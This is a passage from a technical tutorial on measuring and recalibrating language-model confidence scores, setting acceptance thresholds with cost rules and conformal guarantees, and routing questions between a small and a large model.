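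ChatGPT, which had no such training, did just as well by this measure. Its correlations on the four question sets ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, although it almost never stated a confidence below 40%, even when it was wrong. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, its correlation rounded to 1.00, but its average confidence gap was 21.6 percentage points. Han and colleagues noticed the problem and concluded that ChatGPT's scores were hard to use for deciding which answers to accept.

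When a model uses only part of the scale, there are also fewer bins to correlate. Two points lie on a straight line, so with two occupied bins the correlation is 1 or −1 unless their accuracies are equal. With three evenly spaced bins whose accuracies are pure noise, the correlation exceeds 0.9 about one time in seven.

### One curve per task

Pooling tasks can make a confidence score look much better than it is on any one of them. Suppose a model answers 500 questions from task A, all with confidence 0.95, and gets 95% right. It answers 500 from task B, all with confidence 0.70, and gets 50% right. Within each task, every answer has the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 725 correct and 275 wrong answers, and an AUROC of about 0.78.

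*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that explains the difference. It covers repeated attempts at the same problems, but it works for tasks too:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here *λ* is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same task, which is 0.373 in the example. The AUROC is 0.5 for pairs within a task and 0.95 for pairs from different tasks, so the overall AUROC is 0.373 × 0.5 + 0.627 × 0.95 = 0.78. The score only distinguishes between tasks, and the developer already knew which task each answer came from. The GLUE-X plots pooled eight tasks, so some of their slope could have come from differences between tasks.

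Pooling tasks can also hide a good confidence score. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a hard task, where it gives its right answers a confidence of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8. On an easy task, it is right 90% of the time and gives confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. If both tasks have the same number of questions, AUROC is 1 within each task but 0.34 when they are pooled.

How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones can depend heavily on the task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested agreement between sampled answers as a confidence score for Gemini on questions with sound and images. AUROC was 0.72 on the visual questions but 0.45 on the audio questions, where higher agreement went with slightly lower accuracy. A developer who relied on the average AUROC across the four question types, 0.59,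 would have used a misleading score on the audio questions. The paper recommends checking each question type on a small labelled sample before using such a score to withhold answers.

The same issue arises within a task when a model attempts each question several times. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied scores meant to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a job would fail. In one example, an agent attempted two programming problems ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its problem's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each problem.

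In their full datasets, more than 99.93% of pairs consisted of attempts at different problems or by different models. A predictor given only the difficulty of each problem judged attempts with an AUROC of up to 0.945. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar gap for a score based on token probabilities in models that reason before answering. The score's AUROC was 0.80 overall and 0.58 when both answers were to the same question.

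A score that only identifies hard problems can still help with routing, but stopping an attempt that is going wrong requires a score that can tell good attempts from bad ones on the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated both uses with a fixed budget. Choosing which problems to spend the budget on worked better than just stopping attempts that looked likely to fail. Early stopping helped only when AUROC within a problem reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and the early predictors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

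### Testing whether the curve really rises

A dip in the curve may be noise, or it may mean that a higher threshold would accept worse answers. The rank-calibration test from Huang and colleagues measures how far a score is from the property described in the first section, that accuracy rises whenever confidence does. The developer sorts the answers into *B* equal-count bins and, for each bin, finds the share of other bins with confidence at least as high and the share with accuracy at least as high. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average difference between these shares:

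$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\frac{\#\{b'\neq b:\mathrm{acc}_{b'}\ge \mathrm{acc}_b\}}{B-1}-\frac{\#\{b'\neq b:\mathrm{conf}_{b'}\ge \mathrm{conf}_b\}}{B-1}\right|$$

Suppose five bins, from least to most confident, have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 80%, 70% and 90%. The third and fourth bins are out of order, and each contributes a difference of 0.25, so RCE is (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10.

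The method works for scores on any scale, including scores that can't be read as probabilities. For free text, it can average a similarity rating directly, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for calling an answer correct. RCE and ECE measure different things, and Huang and colleagues prove that the two can take any pair of values above zero and up to 0.5.

Their results give another reason to test each task separately. Using Llama 2 Chat, they compared the probability of the whole answer with a measure of how similar several sampled answers were. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RCE was 0.211 for probability and 0.035 for similarity. On SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer, the order reversed, with 0.053 for probability and 0.179 for similarity. These figures come from one setting for sampling and marking, but the reversal also appeared in most other settings.

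RCE ignores how much accuracy changes from one bin to the next. The five bins in the first example are in perfect order, so their RCE is zero even though AUROC is only 0.60. A dip of one percentage point also adds as much error as a dip of twenty, so RCE is sensitive to noise when neighbouring bins have similar accuracy. Huang and colleagues resampled each dataset 20 times to show the variation in results, but say they did not thoroughly analyse the estimate's statistical properties. Tied scores are also a problem, because equal-count bins would have to split the 800 answers at 0.95 arbitrarily.

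Roelofs and colleagues assume that the true curve rises and use this assumption to choose the number of bins. They add bins until the curve first dips, then go back one step. They argue that training by maximum likelihood should produce a rising curve when there is enough data. This method can improve an estimate of ECE, but it can't test for dips because it discards the first curve that has one. The assumption is also less safe for stated confidence or for agreement between samples. Gemini's audio results illustrate this, because AUROC could not be below 0.5 if accuracy never fell as confidence rose.

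### Screening for scores that barely vary

Cacioli proposes a simpler check to run before computing ECE or AUROC. The idea comes from personality tests, which include scales for detecting people who answer "true" to everything. The screen needs a signal with two values, such as a model's choice to keep or withdraw its answer, or a confidence above or below a chosen cut. It looks for three patterns:

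- at least 95% of wrong answers have high confidence;
- at least half of correct answers have low confidence;
- wrong answers have high confidence more often than correct ones.

A score is Invalid if it clearly shows any of these patterns. It is Valid only if it shows none of them and correct answers have high confidence measurably more often than wrong ones. Most remaining cases are Indeterminate.

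Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models that answered 452 two-choice questions and then chose whether to keep each answer. Fifteen were Valid, four were Indeterminate and one was Invalid. The Invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Two of the Indeterminate models kept about 96% of their errors, but they made only 24 and 27 errors, which is too few for a firm verdict. Confirming the first pattern takes at least 35 errors if the model keeps them all, and 139 if it keeps 95%. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 verdicts stayed the same at least 90% of the time.

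The verdict for numerical confidence depends heavily on the cut. The first worked example is Valid with a cut of 0.9, because 83% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones are above the cut. The same data are Invalid with a cut of 0.5, because every answer then counts as high confidence. Of 33 real models that stated their confidence on MMLU questions, 24 were Invalid with a cut of 50, while 28 or 29 were Valid with cuts between 90 and 95. A model can also be Valid when its confidence barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B was Valid with a cut of 95, although its AUROC was 0.505.

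Results also don't carry over from one way of asking for confidence to another. DeepSeek-R1's decisions to keep or withdraw answers were useless as a filter, but its numerical confidence ratings on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Across the 20 models, how well one kind of confidence tracked correctness was almost unrelated to how well the other did.

The evidence for the screen is thin. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, reported that Valid models had an average AUROC of 0.624 and Invalid ones 0.357, and that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was strongly inverted. Cacioli withdrew these claims in November 2026. In one part of the test, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 questions, and the software recorded the refusals as confident mistakes. The comparison was also nearly circular, because the verdicts and the AUROCs came from the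 same replies. Cacioli settled the current rules on the same data, and presents the verdicts as descriptions of those models, not as a validation of the screen.

The same caution applies to an earlier use of the rules. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small models on trivia questions and classified all of them as Invalid, using the first version of the rules and a cut of 50%. The verdicts depend on that cut, and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so their scores contained some information. But the bunching that led to the verdicts is there whichever rules are used, since the models gave an average of 92% of their answers a confidence of at least 95%.

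Cacioli recommends screening at the threshold the system will use and choosing it in advance, because trying several thresholds makes a useless score more likely to pass by chance.

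## Recalibrating the scores and setting a threshold

Once a developer has a tested confidence score, they need a rule for which answers to accept. The right rule depends on what limits review. If reviewers can check only 200 answers a day, the developer should send them the 200 answers most likely to be wrong, and only the order of the scores matters. If reviewers can check any number of answers at a price, the developer must weigh the price of each check against the expected cost of an error, which requires accurate probabilities as well as the right order.

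### A fixed number of reviews

The 1,000 marked answers in the previous section each had one of five confidence scores, from 0.55 to 0.95, and 184 were wrong. The table shows what happens when reviewers start with the least confident answers.

| Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Errors caught by random review | Error rate among accepted answers | Accepted errors as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
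| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| 50 | 22 | 9 | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| 100 | 39 | 18 | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| 200 | 64 | 37 | 15.0% | 12.0% |

Reviewing the 200 least confident answers catches 64 errors, compared with about 37 for 200 answers picked at random. So even a score with an AUROC of 0.60 helps reviewers find many more errors with the same number of reviews. The score can't rank the other 800 answers, because they all have a confidence of 0.95. A developer with time for 300 reviews would have to pick the last 100 at random from those 800, and could expect to find 15 errors in that 100.

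The last two columns are easy to confuse because "5% errors" can mean either. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the error rate among accepted answers the selective risk. Plotting it against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The last column divides the same errors by all 1,000 questions, so it is lower whenever the system withholds any answers.

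Both error rates depend only on how the score orders the answers, so lowering ECE doesn't necessarily improve either. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters after training with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence. The trained models had lower average ECE than the originals, but withholding the least confident answers worked worse on all three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the original models' confidence came from agreement among 16 sampled answers, while the RLCR models stated theirs.

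### When errors and reviews have a price

Suppose a review costs *c* and always produces the right answer, while an accepted error costs *L*. If an answer is right with probability *p*, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *c*. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L<c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{c}{L}$$

The reject rule associated with C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition sets the threshold by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the developer should accept only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right.

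With *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, a developer who trusted the raw scores in the example would accept the 800 answers at 0.95 and review the other 200. The accepted answers include 120 errors, which cost 1,200, and the reviews cost 200, for a total of 1,400. But the answers at 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, so accepting one costs 1.5 on average, more than the 1 it costs to review it. After recalibration, every answer would fall below the threshold and go to review, for a total of 1,000.

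| Cost of an error | Threshold | Accept everything | Review everything | Use raw scores | Use recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 920 | 1,000 | 825 | 800 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,840 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 2,760 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the table, miscalibration adds more to the total cost as errors get more expensive. At error costs of 10 and 15, using the raw scores is worse than reviewing every answer. At error costs of 20 or more, the threshold is at least 0.95, so every answer also goes to review with the raw scores and the difference disappears.

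If every error costs the same, a developer could avoid recalibration by computing the total cost of each possible cut-off on marked answers and choosing the cut-off with the lowest total. In the example, this also leads to reviewing everything. Accurate probabilities become necessary when the cost of an error differs between questions. A support system might handle both a £5 refund and a £5,000 one, and with accurate probabilities the developer can apply the formula to each instead of searching for a separate cut-off for every amount.

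### Three ways to recalibrate

All three common methods learn a correction from held-out answers, which are marked answers not used to train the model. Guo and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers.

Temperature scaling works on a classifier's raw scores. The developer divides every raw score by the same number *T* before applying softmax, so the new confidence is

$$\hat q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

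The classifier from the section on model probabilities has raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and a confidence of 0.79. Dividing the scores by *T* = 2 gives 1.0, 0.25 and −0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.59. The chosen label stays the same because the division doesn't change which score is highest. To find *T*, the developer tries different values on the held-out answers and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. This value is above 1 for an overconfident model and below 1 for an underconfident one.

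Platt scaling needs only one score per answer, so it also works for stated confidence and for agreement between samples. It fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters,

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where *s* is the original score. The developer marks each held-out answer as right or wrong and uses logistic regression to find the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss. If the original score is a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, a sensible choice for *s* is its log odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), after moving any scores of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inwards.

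The best fit for the 1,000 answers is about *a* = 0.58 and *b* = 0.02. It changes the five scores to 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.85, all close to the observed accuracies. ECE falls from 0.097 to 0.003, although the developer would need new answers for a fair test. Because *b* is nearly zero, the fit is almost the same as temperature scaling with *T* = 1.7 on a choice between "right" and "wrong".

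Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The procedure is simple:

1. Sort the held-out answers by score and compute the accuracy at each score.
2. Wherever accuracy falls from one score to the next, merge the two groups and give both their combined accuracy.
3. Repeat until there are no falls left.

Accuracy never falls as the score rises in the 1,000 answers, so isotonic regression returns the five observed accuracies. Accuracy does fall in the first section's example, which had 100 answers at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 40%, 80%, 60% and 85%. Isotonic regression merges the middle two groups and gives both a confidence of 0.70. An answer with a new score gets the value for the nearest scores in the held-out data.

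### What recalibration does to the order

AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score. A strictly increasing map preserves that order and keeps ties as ties, so each of the 150,144 pairs in the example counts the same as before and AUROC does not change. Platt scaling is strictly increasing when *a* is positive. A negative *a* would reverse the order, and is a sign that higher scores went with lower accuracy in the held-out data.

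Temperature scaling also preserves the order when there are two labels, but it may not with three or more. Suppose a classifier gives one question raw scores of 10, 9 and 0, and another 2, 0 and 0. Its confidence is 0.73 on the first question and 0.79 on the second. With *T* = 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58. The order reverses because the second question's two lower-scoring labels together gain more probability from the higher temperature than the first question's do, where only one label scores close to the top. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly.

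Isotonic regression keeps the order of the scores but adds ties. In the four-score example, merging 0.7 and 0.8 raises AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69, because the answers scored 0.8 were less accurate than those scored 0.7. Merging never lowers AUROC on the data used for the fit, but it can on new data if the higher score is in fact more accurate and only looked worse by chance. Ties also leave fewer places to set a threshold, which is a nuisance when stated confidence already bunches at a few values. A developer who uses isotonic regression can keep the raw score to break ties.

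### How well recalibration works

Guo and colleagues measured ECE before and after recalibration on networks that were standard in 2017. Both "Film reviews" rows use the same collection, with two labels in the first row and five in the second.

| Task | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, 100 classes (a 110-layer network) | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| News posts, 20 topics | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
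| Film reviews, two labels | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

Neither method helped on a Reuters news collection whose ECE was already below 0.01. More flexible corrections could make calibration worse, and one with about 10,000 parameters raised ECE on the photos from 0.165 to 0.255 because it fitted the noise in the held-out data. This is a good reason to start with a correction that has only one or two parameters when marked answers are scarce.

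Isotonic regression clearly beat temperature scaling and Platt scaling when Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on maths and factual questions in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Their original score was the average token probability over the whole response. To correct it without knowing which answers were right, they sampled two responses to each question and recorded whether the final answers agreed. They fitted the correction on 400 questions from each dataset. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069. One likely reason isotonic regression did better is that the relation between accuracy and an average over a long chain of reasoning need not follow an S-shaped curve.

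AUROC fell slightly, from 0.655 to 0.647, which extra ties could explain. Recalibration made the confidence scores match actual accuracy much more closely, but it did not help the developer find the errors. To improve the ranking, Zollo and colleagues had to add information by training a small predictor on the model's internal activity, which raised AUROC to 0.708.

Calibrating confidence on agreement between a model's responses, instead of on answers marked for correctness, saves a lot of work. But the calibrated score estimates the chance that another response would agree, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will look reliable. The score matches accuracy only as closely as agreement does. After the correction, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.045 on maths and 0.094 on factual questions. Marking answers is worth the extra work when errors would have serious consequences.

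### What a low error rate costs in correct answers

Many developers can't put a number on *L*. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad an unnecessary handover is compared with a mistake. The usual alternative is to set a target error rate and accept as many answers as possible without exceeding it.

In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described in the first section, cutting errors from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers when the AUROC was 0.71. They put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. For the 52% figure, they generated 25,000 artificial answers and drew the confidence of correct and wrong ones from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results for language models. They then applied isotonic regression,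 which made calibration nearly perfect.

The 52% and 28% figures come from simulation. Yona and colleagues found measured AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on factual questions, but nobody measured the loss of correct answers in those studies for this comparison. Two confidence measures with the same AUROC can also lead to different losses, because the loss depends on how many errors receive the very highest scores. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole trade-off.

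Their 5% is also a share of all questions. After the cut, the system still answers about 41% of the questions, 36% correctly and 5% wrongly, so a user who sees only the accepted answers would find about 12% of them wrong. With the same two distributions, bringing that rate down to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers, rather than 52%. The 97% depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near a confidence of 1, but the choice of error rate still makes a large difference.

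Image classifiers can do much better. Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that sorted small photos into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy. When they set a target of 1% errors among accepted answers, the network answered 78.6% of the test photos and got 0.92% of those wrong. It started with fewer errors, and its confidence scores separated those errors well from the correct answers.

### Bounding the error rate on new answers

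A threshold that gave a 5% error rate on the held-out answers may give 7% in use, just by chance. The risk is greater if the developer tried many thresholds and kept the best, since its low error rate was probably partly luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a bound that holds with high probability. Suppose a threshold accepts *n* held-out answers and *k* of them are wrong. The developer chooses a small risk of failure *δ*, such as 0.05, and solves for *b* in

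$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate were *b*. A higher error rate would make that even less likely, so *b* serves as an upper bound. Their algorithm searches for the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping *b* below the target. Because it tries several thresholds, it divides *δ* by the number tried. A developer can do the same by hand with a short list of thresholds written down beforehand.

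For the 800 answers at 0.95, with 120 errors and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 17.2%, compared with an observed rate of 15%. Dividing *δ* among ten thresholds raises the bound to 18.5%. Even with no errors, a developer needs at least 59 accepted answers to show that the error rate is below 5%, and at least 299 to show that it is below 1%.

Conformal risk control gives a different kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each question that can only stay the same or fall as the system becomes more cautious. For routing, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With *n* held-out questions and a target *α*, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

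$$\frac{\text{accepted errors}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next question is an accepted error. The average loss on a new question is then at most *α*.

With a target of 15%, this rule accepts the 900 answers at 0.85 and 0.95, because (145 + 1)/1,001 is 14.6%. The guarantee applies to accepted errors as a share of all questions. The error rate among accepted answers is 145/900, or 16.1%, which is above the target.

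Using the error rate among accepted answers directly would not solve the problem, because this rate can rise as the threshold rises. In the four-score example, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 raised it from 25% to 27.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise with the threshold.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version of conformal risk control that covers accepted answers. An accepted answer has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and a withheld answer has a loss of *α*. The average loss is at most *α* exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is at most *α*. Raising the threshold past a correct answer increases the loss from 0 to *α*, so the original proof doesn't apply. The new proof relies on the threshold being stable. If removing any one held-out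 answer barely moves the threshold, the error rate can exceed *α* by only a small amount *β*, which the developer can subtract from the target in advance.

In a test on ImageNet, a large photo collection, *β* was estimated at 0.006 using 1,000 held-out examples. The correction raised accuracy among accepted answers from just below the 90% target to just above it. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, so a developer with tied scores would have to break the ties, for instance by adding tiny random amounts. Angelopoulos estimates *β* by resampling the held-out data and leaves it to future work to prove that this is reliable.

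### What the guarantees cover

The conformal guarantees hold on average over both the new question and the held-out sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. A developer has only one held-out sample, and the threshold it produces may be too lenient. When Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated a tumour-detection test with 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 10%, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many of the splits must have gone over 10%, although some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images. The bound from Geifman and El-Yaniv is stricter because it limits the chance that the developer's own threshold is too lenient, but a system that uses it will usually accept fewer answers. The stricter bound is the better choice for a system that will run for months on one threshold.

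A stated limit on errors also needs a procedure that enforces it. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe a system that passes business queries up through four models of increasing cost. They set its thresholds with 500 examples per task and model, and state that at most 5% of queries will end in an accepted answer of poor quality. But they place the threshold so that about 95% of the good answers pass, which doesn't limit how many bad ones pass too. In the 1,000-answer example, the same rule would accept 950 answers, including 162 errors, or 16.2% of all questions. The system did well when they measured it, with 4.2% accepted failures (95% interval 2.5% to 6.6%). This is useful evidence about their system, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule would work elsewhere.

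These methods all assume that held-out and future questions come from the same source, so the guarantees can fail when the questions change. They also assume that the answers were marked correctly and that the developer fixed the score beforehand. A developer who recalibrates therefore needs one set of marked answers to fit the correction and another to choose the threshold. The guarantees apply to the whole mix of questions, so an overall error rate of 5% could be 2% on nine tenths of the questions and 32% on the rest. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each task that has enough marked answers.

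None of the methods guarantees that many answers will pass. In the 1,000-answer example, no threshold brings the error rate among accepted answers below 15%, so a developer with a target of 5% would have to withhold every answer until they found a better score or a better model.

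## Deciding when to pass a question to a second model

The cost rule in the previous section assumed that a review always produces the right answer. A second model also makes mistakes, often on the same questions as the first, so the decision to pass a question on should depend on how much more likely the second model is than the first to answer it correctly.

### The gain from passing a question on

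Suppose the first model is right with probability *p₁* on a given question and the second with probability *p₂*. As before, an accepted error costs *L*, and a call to the second model costs *c*. Accepting the first answer costs (1 − *p₁*)*L* on average, and passing the question on costs *c* + (1 − *p₂*)*L*. Passing it on is cheaper when

$$p_2-p_1>\frac{c}{L}$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal for a cascade of two fixed classifiers. The rule for reviews is the special case in which *p₂* is 1. If a budget limits the number of calls, the developer should pass on the questions with the largest gain, *p₂* − *p₁*.

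Imagine three equally large groups of questions.

| Group | Small model right | Large model right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Hard | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The small model gives each answer a confidence equal to its group's accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its curve rises steeply and its AUROC is 0.84. Alone, the small model gets 58.3% of the questions right and the large model gets 70.7%. The table below shows what happens if the developer can send only one third of the questions to the large model.

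| Questions passed on | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those with the lowest confidence (the hard group) | 60.0% |
| A random third | 62.4% |
| Those with the largest gain (the middle group) | 68.3% |

Routing by confidence does worse than chance here because it passes on the questions that neither model can answer. If each group has 100 questions and an error costs ten times as much as a call, passing on the hard group costs 100 calls and avoids five errors, which saves the cost of only 50 calls. The developer would have done better by accepting every answer from the small model.

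The same confidence score can be harmful at one budget and ideal at another. If the developer could afford to pass on two thirds of the questions, they would send the middle and hard groups, which is the best possible choice. Accuracy would be 70.0%, compared with 66.6% for a random two thirds.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues gives a condition under which a developer can ignore *p₂* when ranking questions. For any two questions *x* and *x′*, it requires

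$$p_1(x)\le p_1(x') \iff p_1(x)-p_2(x)\le p_1(x')-p_2(x')$$

Of any two questions, the one the first model is less likely to get right must also be the one where using the second model raises the chance of a correct answer more. Ranking by *p₁* then gives the highest possible accuracy for every share of questions passed on.

The condition holds if the second model is equally accurate on every question, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. That accuracy need not be high. If the large model in the example were right 50% of the time in every group, the hard group would still gain the most, but the developer should pass on only that group because the other two would lose accuracy.

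Routing by confidence can still work when the second model also gets worse on harder questions, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the first model's. In the example it falls faster, since the large model's accuracy drops by 65 points from the middle group to the hard one and the small model's drops by 40. If the large model got 60% of the hard group right, it would gain 40 points over the small model there, and routing by confidence would send it the right third of the questions.

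To check the condition, the developer can run both models on the same marked questions and plot both accuracies against the first model's confidence. Confidence is a good basis for routing if the distance between the two lines grows as confidence falls.

### Where confidence passes on the wrong questions

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the condition should fail, all with image classifiers. In the first situation, they trained the second model on all the dog photos in ImageNet but only a small share of the other photos, making it a dog specialist. The first model was a smaller classifier trained on everything. When it had low confidence, it often passed on a photo of something other than a dog, which the specialist was bad at classifying.

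A rule based on the difference between the two models' confidence scores did little better than one that ignored the second model's confidence when the second model had also trained on all the photos, but much better when it had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog photos. The difference rule saves no computation because it has to run the second model on every photo, but developers can use it to measure how much they lose by ignoring the second model's confidence.

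The second situation was noisy labels. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to all the training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another image collection. Neither model could learn those classes, so the first model had low confidence on those images, and passing them to the second model was wasteful. Ambiguous questions or an unreliable answer key could cause the same problem for language models.

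In the third situation, the data changed between training and use. The training set had 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare one, but the test set had equal numbers of every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes than the smaller one, so the gain from using it depended on the class as well as on the smaller model's confidence. In all three situations, small networks trained to estimate this gain from the smaller model's output were better than its confidence at deciding which images to pass on, and they didn't require running the larger model on every image.

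### One confidence score, two AUROCs

Another problem is that the same questions are often hard for both language models, as with the hard group in the example. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) derives a formula for how this shared difficulty reduces the value of a confidence score.

Let *a*(*t*) be the accuracy of a two-model cascade that passes on the least confident share *t* of the questions, and *ā*(*t*) its accuracy when it passes on the same share at random. The average advantage over all shares is

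$$\int_0^1\bigl[a(t)-\bar a(t)\bigr]dt=\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\Bigl(A_1-\tfrac12\Bigr)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\Bigl(A_2-\tfrac12\Bigr)$$

where *π₁* and *π₂* are the two models' accuracies. *A₁* is the usual AUROC, for the first model's own answers, and *A₂* measures how well that same score separates the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. A high *A₂* is bad for routing because it means that the questions with low confidence are also the ones the second model gets wrong.

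In the three-group example, *A₁* is 0.843 and *A₂* is 0.886. The two terms are 0.0833 and 0.0800, so routing by confidence beats random choice by only a third of a percentage point on average. Ranking questions by the gain would beat random choice by 3.1 points.

Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores for real models. Every score had an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's own answers. One version of the score depended only on whether the model was right, and another depended as heavily as possible on how many of seven other models got the question wrong. The table gives the first model's results in cascades of up to three models.

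| Benchmark | *A₂*, own correctness only | *A₂*, mostly shared difficulty | Advantage over random, own correctness only | Advantage over random, mostly shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
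| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 | −0.1 |

Most real confidence scores have an AUROC below 0.90, yet on three of the five benchmarks, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 did worse than random choice. A developer who compares confidence scores only by their usual AUROC could therefore pick the wrong one.

Real scores were still useful. Bouchard built cascades from eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o. Half of the questions were used to choose the models and thresholds, and the other half to test them. With nine scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. The seven scores that measured confidence had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

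Allowing three, four or five models instead of two failed to improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. This is partly due to overfitting, because a longer cascade has more thresholds that can be fitted to chance patterns in the data. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting could not lower their scores, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. These results come from one pool of models, but they give a developer good reason to start with two.

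### Errors that the second model can fix

Bouchard's formula explains why a score can be good at finding errors but much worse at finding the errors worth passing to a second model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) measured both abilities on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the small model and the 12-billion-parameter version as the large one.

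They sampled ten answers from the small model, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. This entropy is zero when all ten answers have the same meaning and highest when they all differ. The accuracies they report for 250 problems imply the following split.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
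| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The small model got 62.8% of the problems wrong, but the large model could fix fewer than a third of those errors, or 20% of all the problems. Entropy identified the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871 and the problems that the large model would fix with an AUROC of 0.734. On a second sample of 150 problems, the two figures were 0.863 and 0.648.

Using entropy to choose which 56% of the problems to pass to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for passing on the same share at random and 48.4% when the large model answered everything. Routing could beat the large model alone because the small model still answered some of the 8.8% of problems that only it got right. A perfect router would have reached 57.2%.

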